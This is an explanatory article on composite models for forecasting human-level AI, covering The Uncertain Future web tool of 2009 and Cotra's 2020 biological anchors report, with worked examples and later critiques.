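# Composite models for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive

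## How a composite model turns estimates into a date

A composite timeline model forecasts when AI will reach human level, meaning that it can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The model's builder estimates several parts of that question separately and combines the estimates by a stated rule. Typical parts are the amount of computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI, the yearly growth in the computation companies can buy, and the pace at which researchers find more efficient methods. Whoever runs the model enters a number for each part and gets a year or, more often, a range of years with probabilities. One early model, a web tool called The Uncertain Future, dates from 2009, and forecasters were still revising their models in November 2026.

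Forecasters can also arrive at a date without a composite model. A survey asks experts for their dates and reports the middle answer. A single-trend extrapolation extends one line on a graph. For instance, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A forecaster using unaided judgement weighs all the arguments in their head. Surveys and unaided judgement provide no way to trace a date back to the belief that produced it. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the field in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, complained that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about. Even when he seemed to change someone's mind about one piece of their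 reasoning, their overall date rarely moved. In a composite model, anyone can change that piece and compute how far the date moves. But every part needs a number, and the AI Futures Project concedes that only some of the numbers in its model rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Composite models grew out of a simpler method, in which Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power to see when machines would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040, and Kurzweil chose 2029, which he has kept. Since 2001, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028.

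The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with what most people would have said at the time, although Moravec's first date was wrong. In 2016, Muehlhauser gave the method very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and a hardware trend leaves out software. It seemed to him that forecasters who did add an allowance for the difficulty of software had based it on intuition. Later models kept the hardware trend and added a separate number for software.

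### What goes into the model

The builder first has to define a milestone precisely, because "human-level AI" is too vague for a formula and changing any figure in the definition changes the date. Muehlhauser's definition, for example, required a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

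The model then needs parameters, the numbers or ranges that someone must supply before it can run. Many concern computation, which forecasters count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a company uses ten times as many FLOP as in the base year, with methods that need half as many for the same result, it has twenty times the effective compute.

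Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead point out in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody can measure an efficiency gain without first choosing a test for whether two systems are equally capable. They also increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute can determine how capable a system is. Most composite models still rely on effective compute.

The model then needs a rule that turns the parameters into a date, and a way to reflect uncertainty about the parameters in that date. The rule is a single division in the smallest models, while in the largest a computer solves a set of equations step by step through time, with AI speeding up its own development.

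### A model in one line

Suppose that human-level AI arrives once effective compute reaches some required level, and that effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Then:

**years to arrival = log(required effective compute ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

The formula uses logarithms because effective compute is multiplied by the growth factor each year. After *t* years, it equals its present level times the growth factor raised to the power *t*. Setting that equal to the required level and solving for *t* gives the formula. The logarithms can use any base, but base ten is convenient because the numerator is then the gap in orders of magnitude.

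Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the best-known model of this family, provides the numbers for a worked example. It puts the gap to be crossed from 2020 at twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the requirement is therefore 10^35 FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 methods. The retrospective also gives two annual growth factors, 3.6x from the older forecasts and 10.7x from later data.

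- At 3.6x a year, the logarithm of the growth factor is 0.556. Twelve divided by 0.556 is about 21.6 years, so the milestone arrives in 2041 or 2042.
- At 10.7x a year, the logarithm is 1.029. Twelve divided by 1.029 is about 11.7 years, so the milestone arrives in 2031 or 2032.

Nothing about the AI itself differs between the two cases. One input changed, and the date moved by ten years.

The requirement also affects the date, though less than its large uncertainty might suggest. Each extra order of magnitude adds 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and just under one year at the faster. If 10^35 is too low by a factor of a thousand, the forecast date moves later by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster.

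This toy model holds growth constant for a decade or two, but the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth will slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over part of AI research and speeds up progress. And it treats the required level as known, though no one has yet built human-level AI.

The same arithmetic works on quantities other than computation. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described a three-parameter model built on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks the uplift minus one and assumes this difference doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the point where AI could replace a company's programmers.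 The difference then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The present uplift is the disputed input, since Kokotajlo thought it could be as low as 1.04x. If it is, and the other two estimates stay the same, the growth takes nearly nine doublings and the date moves to the spring of 2030.

### From single numbers to a spread of dates

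Nobody knows the growth factor or the gap precisely, so most recent models give each parameter a distribution, which specifies how likely each possible value is. The usual way to calculate with these distributions is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every parameter from its distribution, works out the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The dates then form a distribution. Its median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone, and its 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth have.

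As an illustration only, the one-line model can be run with a gap of anywhere from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude and a growth factor of anywhere from 3.6x to 10.7x, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The median run takes 15.1 years and reaches human-level AI in early 2035. A tenth of the runs reach it by early 2031, and nine-tenths by late 2040. The earliest runs reach it in 2028 and the last in 2047.

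The spread of dates is lopsided, even though both inputs are symmetric. It rises fairly steeply to a peak in 2034, then falls more gradually, with a longer tail of later dates. This happens because the model divides by the growth rate. Moving growth from the middle of its range to the fast end makes the date 3.5 years earlier, while moving it to the slow end makes the date 6.4 years later.

Published forecasts are skewed much further toward late dates. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of its model, Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for when AI would replace human programmers at an AI company had a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because growth in computing power and the research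 workforce slows over time in its model, so a run that misses the early dates can arrive much later.

With a spread of this shape, "the predicted year" can mean several things. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the year they then considered most likely, but their medians were later. Many readers took the year in the title for a median, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to correct misunderstandings.

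A model that uses single numbers where it should use ranges will also produce an overconfident forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this criticism of the 2020 model behind the worked example. That model used fixed values for the price trend of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider typical.

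Even a full simulation accounts only for the uncertainties its builder thought to include. Forecasters therefore often adjust the model's output by judgement and publish the result as a second figure, called the all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's median of mid-2032 was one of these. The model had given late 2030 with his own parameters, and he added a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he could not identify and a possible shortage of training data.

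### Why dates for different milestones do not compare

Each model replaces human-level AI with something narrower, and the replacements differ a good deal.

| Milestone | What has to be true | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI has had an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's | Economy and society |
| Superhuman Coder | AI codes as productively as an AI company would if all its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and came in 30 copies each | Coding |
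| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose every human programmer than give up AI for coding | Coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can run AI software research without people, and chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher | AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or outdoes the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work | Cognitive work in general |
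| 99% automation of AI research | AI does more than 99% of the work of AI research and development | AI research |

Some of these milestones have a fixed order. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must by definition also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it can't arrive first within a single model. The gap between them depends on the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from only 35% to 65%.

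Transformative AI does not fit into this sequence because it concerns effects on the world, which can come long after the capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that American factories saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. They expect software to spread faster. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

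The forecast date can depend heavily on the definition of human-level AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions sound nearly alike.

Different headline dates do not necessarily mean that forecasters disagree. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder in mid-2028. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has a median of late 2032. METR's more demanding milestone and its deliberately conservative assumptions each account for part of the four-year gap, but the two dates alone cannot show how much.

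Comparing two models' dates requires running both models to the same milestone. When the AI Futures Project compared its new model with its previous one, it used the new one to compute a date for Superhuman Coder, the old headline milestone, even though it had already replaced that milestone with Automated Coder. The forecasts' conditions must match too. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have given dates assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Someone who expects such a slowdown could accept every number in their model and still forecast a later date.

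## The Uncertain Future (2009): a web tool that asks the user for every number

The Uncertain Future, a project of the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was a web application that turned a visitor's beliefs into a forecast of human-level AI. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it that July at a European conference on computing and philosophy, in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They intended it to produce a forecast from experts' answers and to show visitors what their own answers implied. The paper provides a set of questions and a rule for combining the answers, but it gives no date for human-level AI, so later events can't prove its forecast right or wrong.

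The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes human-level AI as a machine that solves problems, takes initiative and achieves goals about as competently as a person. It could be worse than people at some things and need not be conscious. This definition is much looser than Muehlhauser's, which includes a list of occupations and a limit on cost, so two visitors could have entered the same year with quite different machines in mind.

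### Distributions in place of stories

Many futurists of the time each told one story about how AI would arrive, even where others were just as confident of a different one. Rayhawk and colleagues thought too many things affect AI over several decades for one scenario to represent the rest. They also cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that even experts put too much confidence in a specific scenario they can easily picture. Extending a trend line seemed little safer to them, because the conditions behind the trend can change. They worried that policymakers would then neglect the broad "everything else" category of outcomes.

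If a story needs five independent developments, each with a 70% chance of going as expected, the whole story has a 17% chance. Rayhawk and colleagues report, without giving figures, that for many users the main scenario held less than half of the total probability.

The tool therefore asked for a distribution in almost every answer, usually a lognormal one. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale it has one hump and a long tail toward high values, so it is called heavy-tailed. The builders chose it because the product of many independent factors tends toward this shape, and because they expected users' uncertainty to span orders of magnitude. For answers in years, they measured time from 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began.

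### The questions and the ready-made answers

On the tool's home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the builders divide the forecast into four parts. Together these contain thirteen questions.

| Part | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Could a non-biological machine ever reach human level? | One percentage |
| Business as usual | When will Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, level off? | A year, with a normal distribution around it |
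| | How much computing power does it take to simulate a human brain? | Lognormal |
| | How much money will the best-funded project have? | Lognormal |
| | When will neuroscientists know enough to copy the brain in software? | Lognormal, from 1950 |
| | When will someone build human-level AI without copying the brain? | Lognormal, from 1950 |
| Catastrophe | How likely is a nuclear war that sets science back severely? | A yearly rate with a range, for 2010 and for 2070 |
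| | How likely is any other catastrophe on that scale? | The same |
| Human enhancement | How far will general brain-boosting methods raise researchers' output by 2070? | Lognormal multiplier |
| | When will it cost $1,000 to read a genome? | Lognormal, from 1950 |
| | When will biologists be able to make sperm and eggs artificially? | Lognormal, from 1950 |
| | How many ordinary scientists could one scientist selected as an embryo replace? | Lognormal multiplier, 50 years after cheap genomes |
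| | How many such children will people conceive each year? | Lognormal, at the start and 50 years later |

Visitors shaped each curve with the mouse. Short summaries of experts' views appeared next to the questions, and many had a button that entered a matching answer. For the opening question, the button for the physicist Stephen Hawking entered 90%, and the one for the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no program is sufficient for thinking, entered 5%.

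The builders had to invent many of these numbers. For example, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2002 that human-level AI might take five years or 500. The builders turned this remark into a probability curve with a median of about 2150 and a 5% chance of arrival before about 2043, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that it might take five years.

### From the answers to a probability for each year

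The calculation is simple enough to follow by hand for a single year, and 2050 will do.

The builders treat AI that copies the brain separately from every other design. In *A5 Math*, one of the tool's help pages, they make brain-copying AI depend on three conditions and multiply their probabilities:

**P(brain-copying AI by year T) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by T) × P(enough neuroscience by T)**

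There is enough hardware when the best-funded project's budget, multiplied by computing power per dollar, exceeds the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The model treats the budget and the brain's requirement as unknown but constant from 2010 to 2070. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially, then flattens toward a ceiling set by the date the visitor gives for the end of Moore's law.

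Suppose a visitor expects computing to have levelled off by 2050 at 10^12 operations per second per dollar, and the project's budget to be $1 billion, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on each. For the brain's requirement, the visitor loads the curve that the builders attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which has a median of 10^19.3 operations per second and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The project can then typically buy 10^21 operations per second, 1.7 orders of magnitude more than it needs. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 1² + 1² + 3², or 3.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a 70% chance of enough hardware. If the visitor were surer about the brain's requirement, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance would be 84%.

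Suppose the visitor chooses a median of 2035 for neuroscience, with about two-thirds of the probability between 2017 and 2057. The chance of having the necessary knowledge by 2050 is then 76%. With Hawking's 90% for possibility in principle, the chance of brain-copying AI by 2050 is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.76, or 48%.

For AI of any other design, the visitor draws a single curve directly. The builders' curve for Bostrom's views has its median at 2050, which means a 50% chance by that year. *A6 Math* adds this to the 48% chance for the first kind of AI and subtracts the product of the two, so that futures with both kinds aren't counted twice. The result is 0.48 + 0.50 − 0.24, or 74%.

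Human enhancement shifts this curve earlier. *A9 Math* measures progress in "science years", each equal to the work 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a year. Extra researchers could come from iterated embryo selection, a technique nobody had yet developed, in which biologists would breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory and pick the best genomes each time. If parents conceived 10,000 such children a year and each child grew up to do the work of two ordinary scientists, each year's group would add a fifth of a science year annually from age twenty.

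A simpler example assumes that only general brain-boosting matters, and that it raises everyone's output steadily from 1x in 2010 to 2x in 2070. Researchers then complete about 51 science years in the 40 calendar years to 2050. The model therefore assigns the 2061 probability to 2050, which raises the chance of human-level AI from 74% to 81%.

Following *A8 Math*, the tool builds a separate curve for catastrophes by accumulating the visitor's yearly rates over time. A 1% yearly rate of nuclear war gives a 33% chance of at least one by 2050, and a 0.5% rate for all other catastrophes gives 18%. Combining them by the same rule as the two kinds of AI gives 45%. The ready-made curve for Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who studied nuclear risk, has a median of 1% a year and a 90% range of 0.2% to 5%. Including this uncertainty raises the chance of nuclear war by 2050 from 33% to 38%, because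 the world may be persistently more prone to war than the median suggests.

The last step, in *A10 Math*, combines the chances of AI and catastrophe as 0.81 + 0.45 − 0.36, or 90%. This is the chance that human-level AI or a catastrophe has ended business as usual by 2050. The final graph shows this combined chance, although the tool's stated purpose on the home page was to help with the question "When will human-level AI be invented?" With these answers, the chance of reaching 2050 with human-level AI and without a catastrophe is 81% of 55%, or about 45%.

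### What made-up probabilities are worth

Few visitors were likely to know much about both neuroscience and nuclear strategy, and the builders expected them to ask whether invented numbers mean anything. They answer in the FAQ that a probability is a betting rate, and that people already rely on such rates. Someone stepping off a kerb checks for cars but not for falling anvils, without having seen statistics on anvils. People can also judge that a human colony on Mars is likelier than one on Neptune, though neither has ever existed. The builders also cite "Dutch book" theorems, which show that someone whose betting rates break the rules of probability will act self-defeatingly in some circumstances.

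All this gives visitors a reason to state probabilities and keep them consistent, but the builders acknowledged that the results can still be badly wrong. People make their ranges too narrow, so The Uncertain Future's FAQ advises visitors to widen them. Their estimates also shift toward any number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, so visitors should form their own estimates instead of adjusting the defaults. Retaking the questionnaire later and averaging the answers can help.

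The advice about anchoring fits poorly with the site's design, which put a column of experts and "load" buttons beside the box. Rayhawk and colleagues saw those experts as a strength. In their example, a visitor named Bob knows nothing about nuclear risk, defers to the experts on it, and saves his own judgement for questions he understands. Deferring is sensible where a consensus exists, but Hellman, according to the tool's own notes, had searched the literature and found no other estimate of the annual probability.

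The builders claim little about whether estimating piece by piece gives better results. They say that two ways to reach an answer are better than one. If a visitor's overall hunch differs wildly from the tool's result, at least one of them is wrong. The hunch may come from combining the pieces badly, in which case the tool should improve on it. But it may also contain information that none of the questions cover, and the builders think it is less obvious which estimate to trust in that case. They cite no experiments on the point, although psychologists have run some. They are more confident that two people who disagree about AI can find the particular piece they disagree about. Seven years later, Muehlhauser found that most forecasts didn't make this possible.

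### What the visitor could not change

The builders wrote that they had made "as few assumptions as possible", but many remained. Because Rayhawk and colleagues had fixed the model's structure, every visitor's forecast depended on those assumptions.

The assumption that The Uncertain Future discusses most openly is that nearly all the visitor's uncertainties are independent. The FAQ gives an example of why they are not. A working simulation that has to copy the brain neuron by neuron will need more hardware and more neuroscience, while a coarse copy will need less of both. In the worked example, the chance of having enough of both by 2050 is 53% if they are independent, but could be as high as 70% if the same discoveries settle both. The chance of brain-copying AI would then be 63% instead of 48%. Assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. If brain-copying AI and other designs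 tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 74% toward 50%. The tool has no setting for this correlation.

A second problem is that the opening question is about whether any non-biological human-level AI is possible, yet the formula applies the answer only to AI that copies the brain. A visitor who loads Searle's 5% for that question and Bostrom's curve for other designs gets a 51% chance of human-level AI by 2050, despite having given only a 5% chance that such AI is possible at all. This is the kind of inconsistency the tool was meant to expose. The visitor could avoid it by drawing a much later curve for other designs. But according to the instructions for the brain-simulation question, the tool allows for such doubts automatically, so a visitor could easily assume that it does so throughout.

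The lognormal shape also causes problems. About 13% of the Bostrom curve lies before 2010, in years that had already passed without human-level AI, and *A6 Math* describes no step that removes it. A lognormal also has only one peak, so a visitor who thinks matching the brain would take either a modest computer or an impossibly large one has to put the peak somewhere in between. When asked for more flexible curves, the builders replied that "the world doesn't fit into a web app".

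In hindsight, the most damaging choice seems to be how the tool divides its questions. Four of the five questions under business as usual concern copying the brain, but today's leading AI systems came from training large networks on data. For AI that isn't copied from a brain, the tool asks only for a date, with no breakdown into hardware, money or algorithms. It therefore returns the visitor's unaided judgement unchanged for the path that AI actually took.

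Even for brain-copying AI, the hardware calculation leaves out most of what later models track. The tool's notes on Moore's law describe computing power per dollar as doubling every eighteen months, or about 1.6x a year. The growth factors in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective are higher, at 3.6x and 10.7x, because they also include growing budgets and better algorithms. The Uncertain Future holds the budget fixed for sixty years. A visitor who expects spending to rise can enter a larger budget, but it will then apply in 2010 too. Human enhancement is the only thing in the tool that speeds up research. The tool leaves out AI that helps with AI research, which drives many of the later models.

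Wider distributions, the builders' remedy for overconfidence, can't fix any of this. A visitor can enter a very wide distribution for the budget, but that doesn't make the budget grow.

Rayhawk and colleagues called the tool an early trial with many simplifications. They hoped to follow it with a platform where people could build models together and add new variables and effects, so that users could change the model's structure as well as its numbers. The home page of The Uncertain Future described the application as still in beta. A later version of the page, from after the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still required Java 6. Modern browsers no longer support the plug-in that ran Java programs, so the original tool doesn't work in them. The source code, help pages and ready-made expert curves are still available in a public repository.

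## The biological anchors report of 2020

The Uncertain Future broke down only one route to human-level AI, copying the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled the route AI companies were taking, training ever larger neural networks on ever more data. She started from the brain's computing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, but used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level machine, whereas they had compared it with the power of a finished one.

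*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra pictured a model capable enough to raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She then forecast how fast better methods would lower that requirement, and how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the number of FLOP a company could afford. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount overtakes the requirement. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this approach treats computation as the main bottleneck and uses it as a measurable stand-in for progress in AI. Cotra released the work as a draft, with spreadsheets in which readers could replace her numbers with their own.

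### From a brain to a training run

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used six "anchors", quantities from biology that might be roughly the right size. For three of them, she assumed that a transformative model would be a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She estimated these three in four steps.

The first is the computation needed to run the model. Her central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied it by ten, to 10^16, because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than nature's.

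The second is the number of adjustable connections in the network. Networks of the time performed a fairly steady number of operations per connection each time they ran. From that ratio she estimated about 3 × 10^14 connections, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The third is the number of training examples. Larger networks need more examples, and she interprets the evidence as showing that the number needed grows a little more slowly than the number of connections. Her final figures imply about 10^14 examples.

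The fourth is the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience a network needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. If the task is to predict the next word, a second or so is enough. If the task is to run a company, it might take years. The formula is then:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples**

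With examples about nine hours long, or 32,000 seconds, this gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into three anchors, with horizons of up to 17 minutes (short), about 12 days (medium), and 32 years (long).

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on how slowly machines learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar program needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. An AI that took over large parts of the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so it would have to emerge from training. Evolution produced the human method through selection over whole generations, and a training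 run might need trials of similar length.

Trainers have ways to shorten training trials. A person can approve or reject each step without waiting for the final outcome, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Long decisions can also be made up of short pieces of reasoning. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. For example, OpenAI's Dota program trained with a horizon of only two minutes but beat professionals at a game that lasts about twenty.

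Most jobs mix skills of many lengths, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. She had no data from which to choose the share. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training with the longer horizon takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

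### A genome, a lifetime and all of evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power and the long horizon but assumes far fewer connections. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched only through genomes, not through every possible arrangement of a brain. Cotra was sceptical because, if the anchor were right, researchers could already have trained a program to learn new video games as fast as a person for a little over $2 million, and nobody had done so.

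The lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as children. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because existing programs needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal brain since neurons first appeared, some 600 million years ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's brain ran at about 10,000 FLOP per second, like a nematode worm's, and that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. She thought a designer could get by with less computation, for example by using smaller populations, but left the figure unchanged because she might also have undercounted. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt,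 2023) reviews the criticisms of this anchor and works out an alternative from thermodynamics.

Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution and a probability that it described the smallest training run that would work. She ruled out values below the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar and lowered the probability of values up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have succeeded. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median tenfold.

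| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Probability | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
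| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

She arrived at the probabilities by judgement and said so. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### What a company could afford

The last two columns of the table show Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She also needed to forecast spending and the price of computing.

She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, a ceiling somewhat above what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount would double every two and a half years until it had grown about 2.5 million-fold.

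These inputs are enough to check whether a training run would be affordable in a given year, such as 2050. The largest economy would then produce about $50 trillion a year, so spending on a training run would be capped at about $500 billion. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the whole budget would buy about 2 × 10^32. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is well within the budget. The long-horizon requirement would still be 10^34 FLOP, about fifty times what the budget could buy.

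With the full distributions, the model gave a 10% chance that someone could afford the necessary training run by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. A later comparison by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute puts the figure for 2050 at about 46%.

Transformative AI could arrive later than the date when someone can afford the training run, because researchers might lack suitable data or governments might intervene. It could also arrive earlier if a cheaper route turned up first. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that put the median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

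### Do the anchors constrain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute behind The Uncertain Future, rejected the whole method. He argued that the brain's computation reflects the design that evolution happened to find. A network of the same size using current methods might fall far short of a person, and a better method might need far less computation. He thought AI would probably arrive through a new paradigm, which would change too much to be expressed as a yearly improvement in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 on any budget but many people could build by 1920. Yudkowsky also expected the new paradigm to come early, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to find something better.

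Cotra had one rough test of whether the anchors were in the right range. Her method implied that the AI of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than a bee and much less capable than a mouse, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. If her estimates were ten orders of magnitude too low, that AI should have been less capable than a fruit fly, and if they were ten orders too high, it should have been about as capable as a monkey. The test can catch only enormous errors, and it depends on someone's impression of how, for example, a StarCraft program compares with an insect.

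Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and so was not a neutral party, defended the work in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised, but valued the model for the limits it put on the date rather than for its exact median. The evolution anchor provides one such limit. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that transformative AI would require no more computation than evolution used. If so, and if computing keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving as she forecast, transformative AI will become affordable this century even without a new paradigm, and a new paradigm could only bring the date forward.

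Read this way, the model is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky believed, because he expected an earlier date than Cotra did and a latest plausible date does not rule that out. But this defence requires giving up the median of 2052, the number most readers remembered, and it provides little information about how soon AI might arrive. Even the latest plausible date depends on chip prices falling for another half a century and algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient.

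Another response is to estimate the computing requirement without using biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also combines spending, hardware, algorithms and a requirement, but it bases the requirement on neural scaling laws, the measured relationship between a network's performance and the computation used to train it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked back at the dispute in February 2026. He found no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had described. AI had improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, as Cotra had assumed. The closest thing to a paradigm shift was the arrival around 2024 of models that use more computation while answering, but he thought this change was too small to explain the error in Cotra's forecast. He still credited Yudkowsky with being right about the date. Yudkowsky had argued that AI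 would come before 2050 either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because someone would replace them, and the first explanation now looks likely.

Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the economy. This seems premature. Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do, and the two differ whenever training on short examples generalizes to long tasks. No one had tested the anchor at the scale it requires, either. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates the effective compute of the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP, relative to 2022 methods. Relative to 2020 methods, that is perhaps 10^28 FLOP, a thousandth of the short-horizon median.

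### The inputs against five years of data

Crox was checking a model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built on Cotra's in 2023. But the two models share most of their growth assumptions, so the comparison covers both. Crox took his measurements from Epoch AI. The table compares his figures with Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025, before any ceiling takes effect. The numbers are yearly multiples, so 1.4x means growth of 40% a year.

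| What grows | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's model | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | about 1.9x | about 2.5x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | very slow growth | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x | about 1.3x | about 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | about 2.5x | about 12x |

Astral Codex Ten presents the same comparison with slightly different totals. It gives 3.6x as both the measured growth in physical computation and the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Crox gives 2.5x for the expected growth. In the one-line model at the start, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 2041 or 2042 at 3.6x a year, but at 2.5x it takes thirty years, until 2050, which is the date Cotra published.

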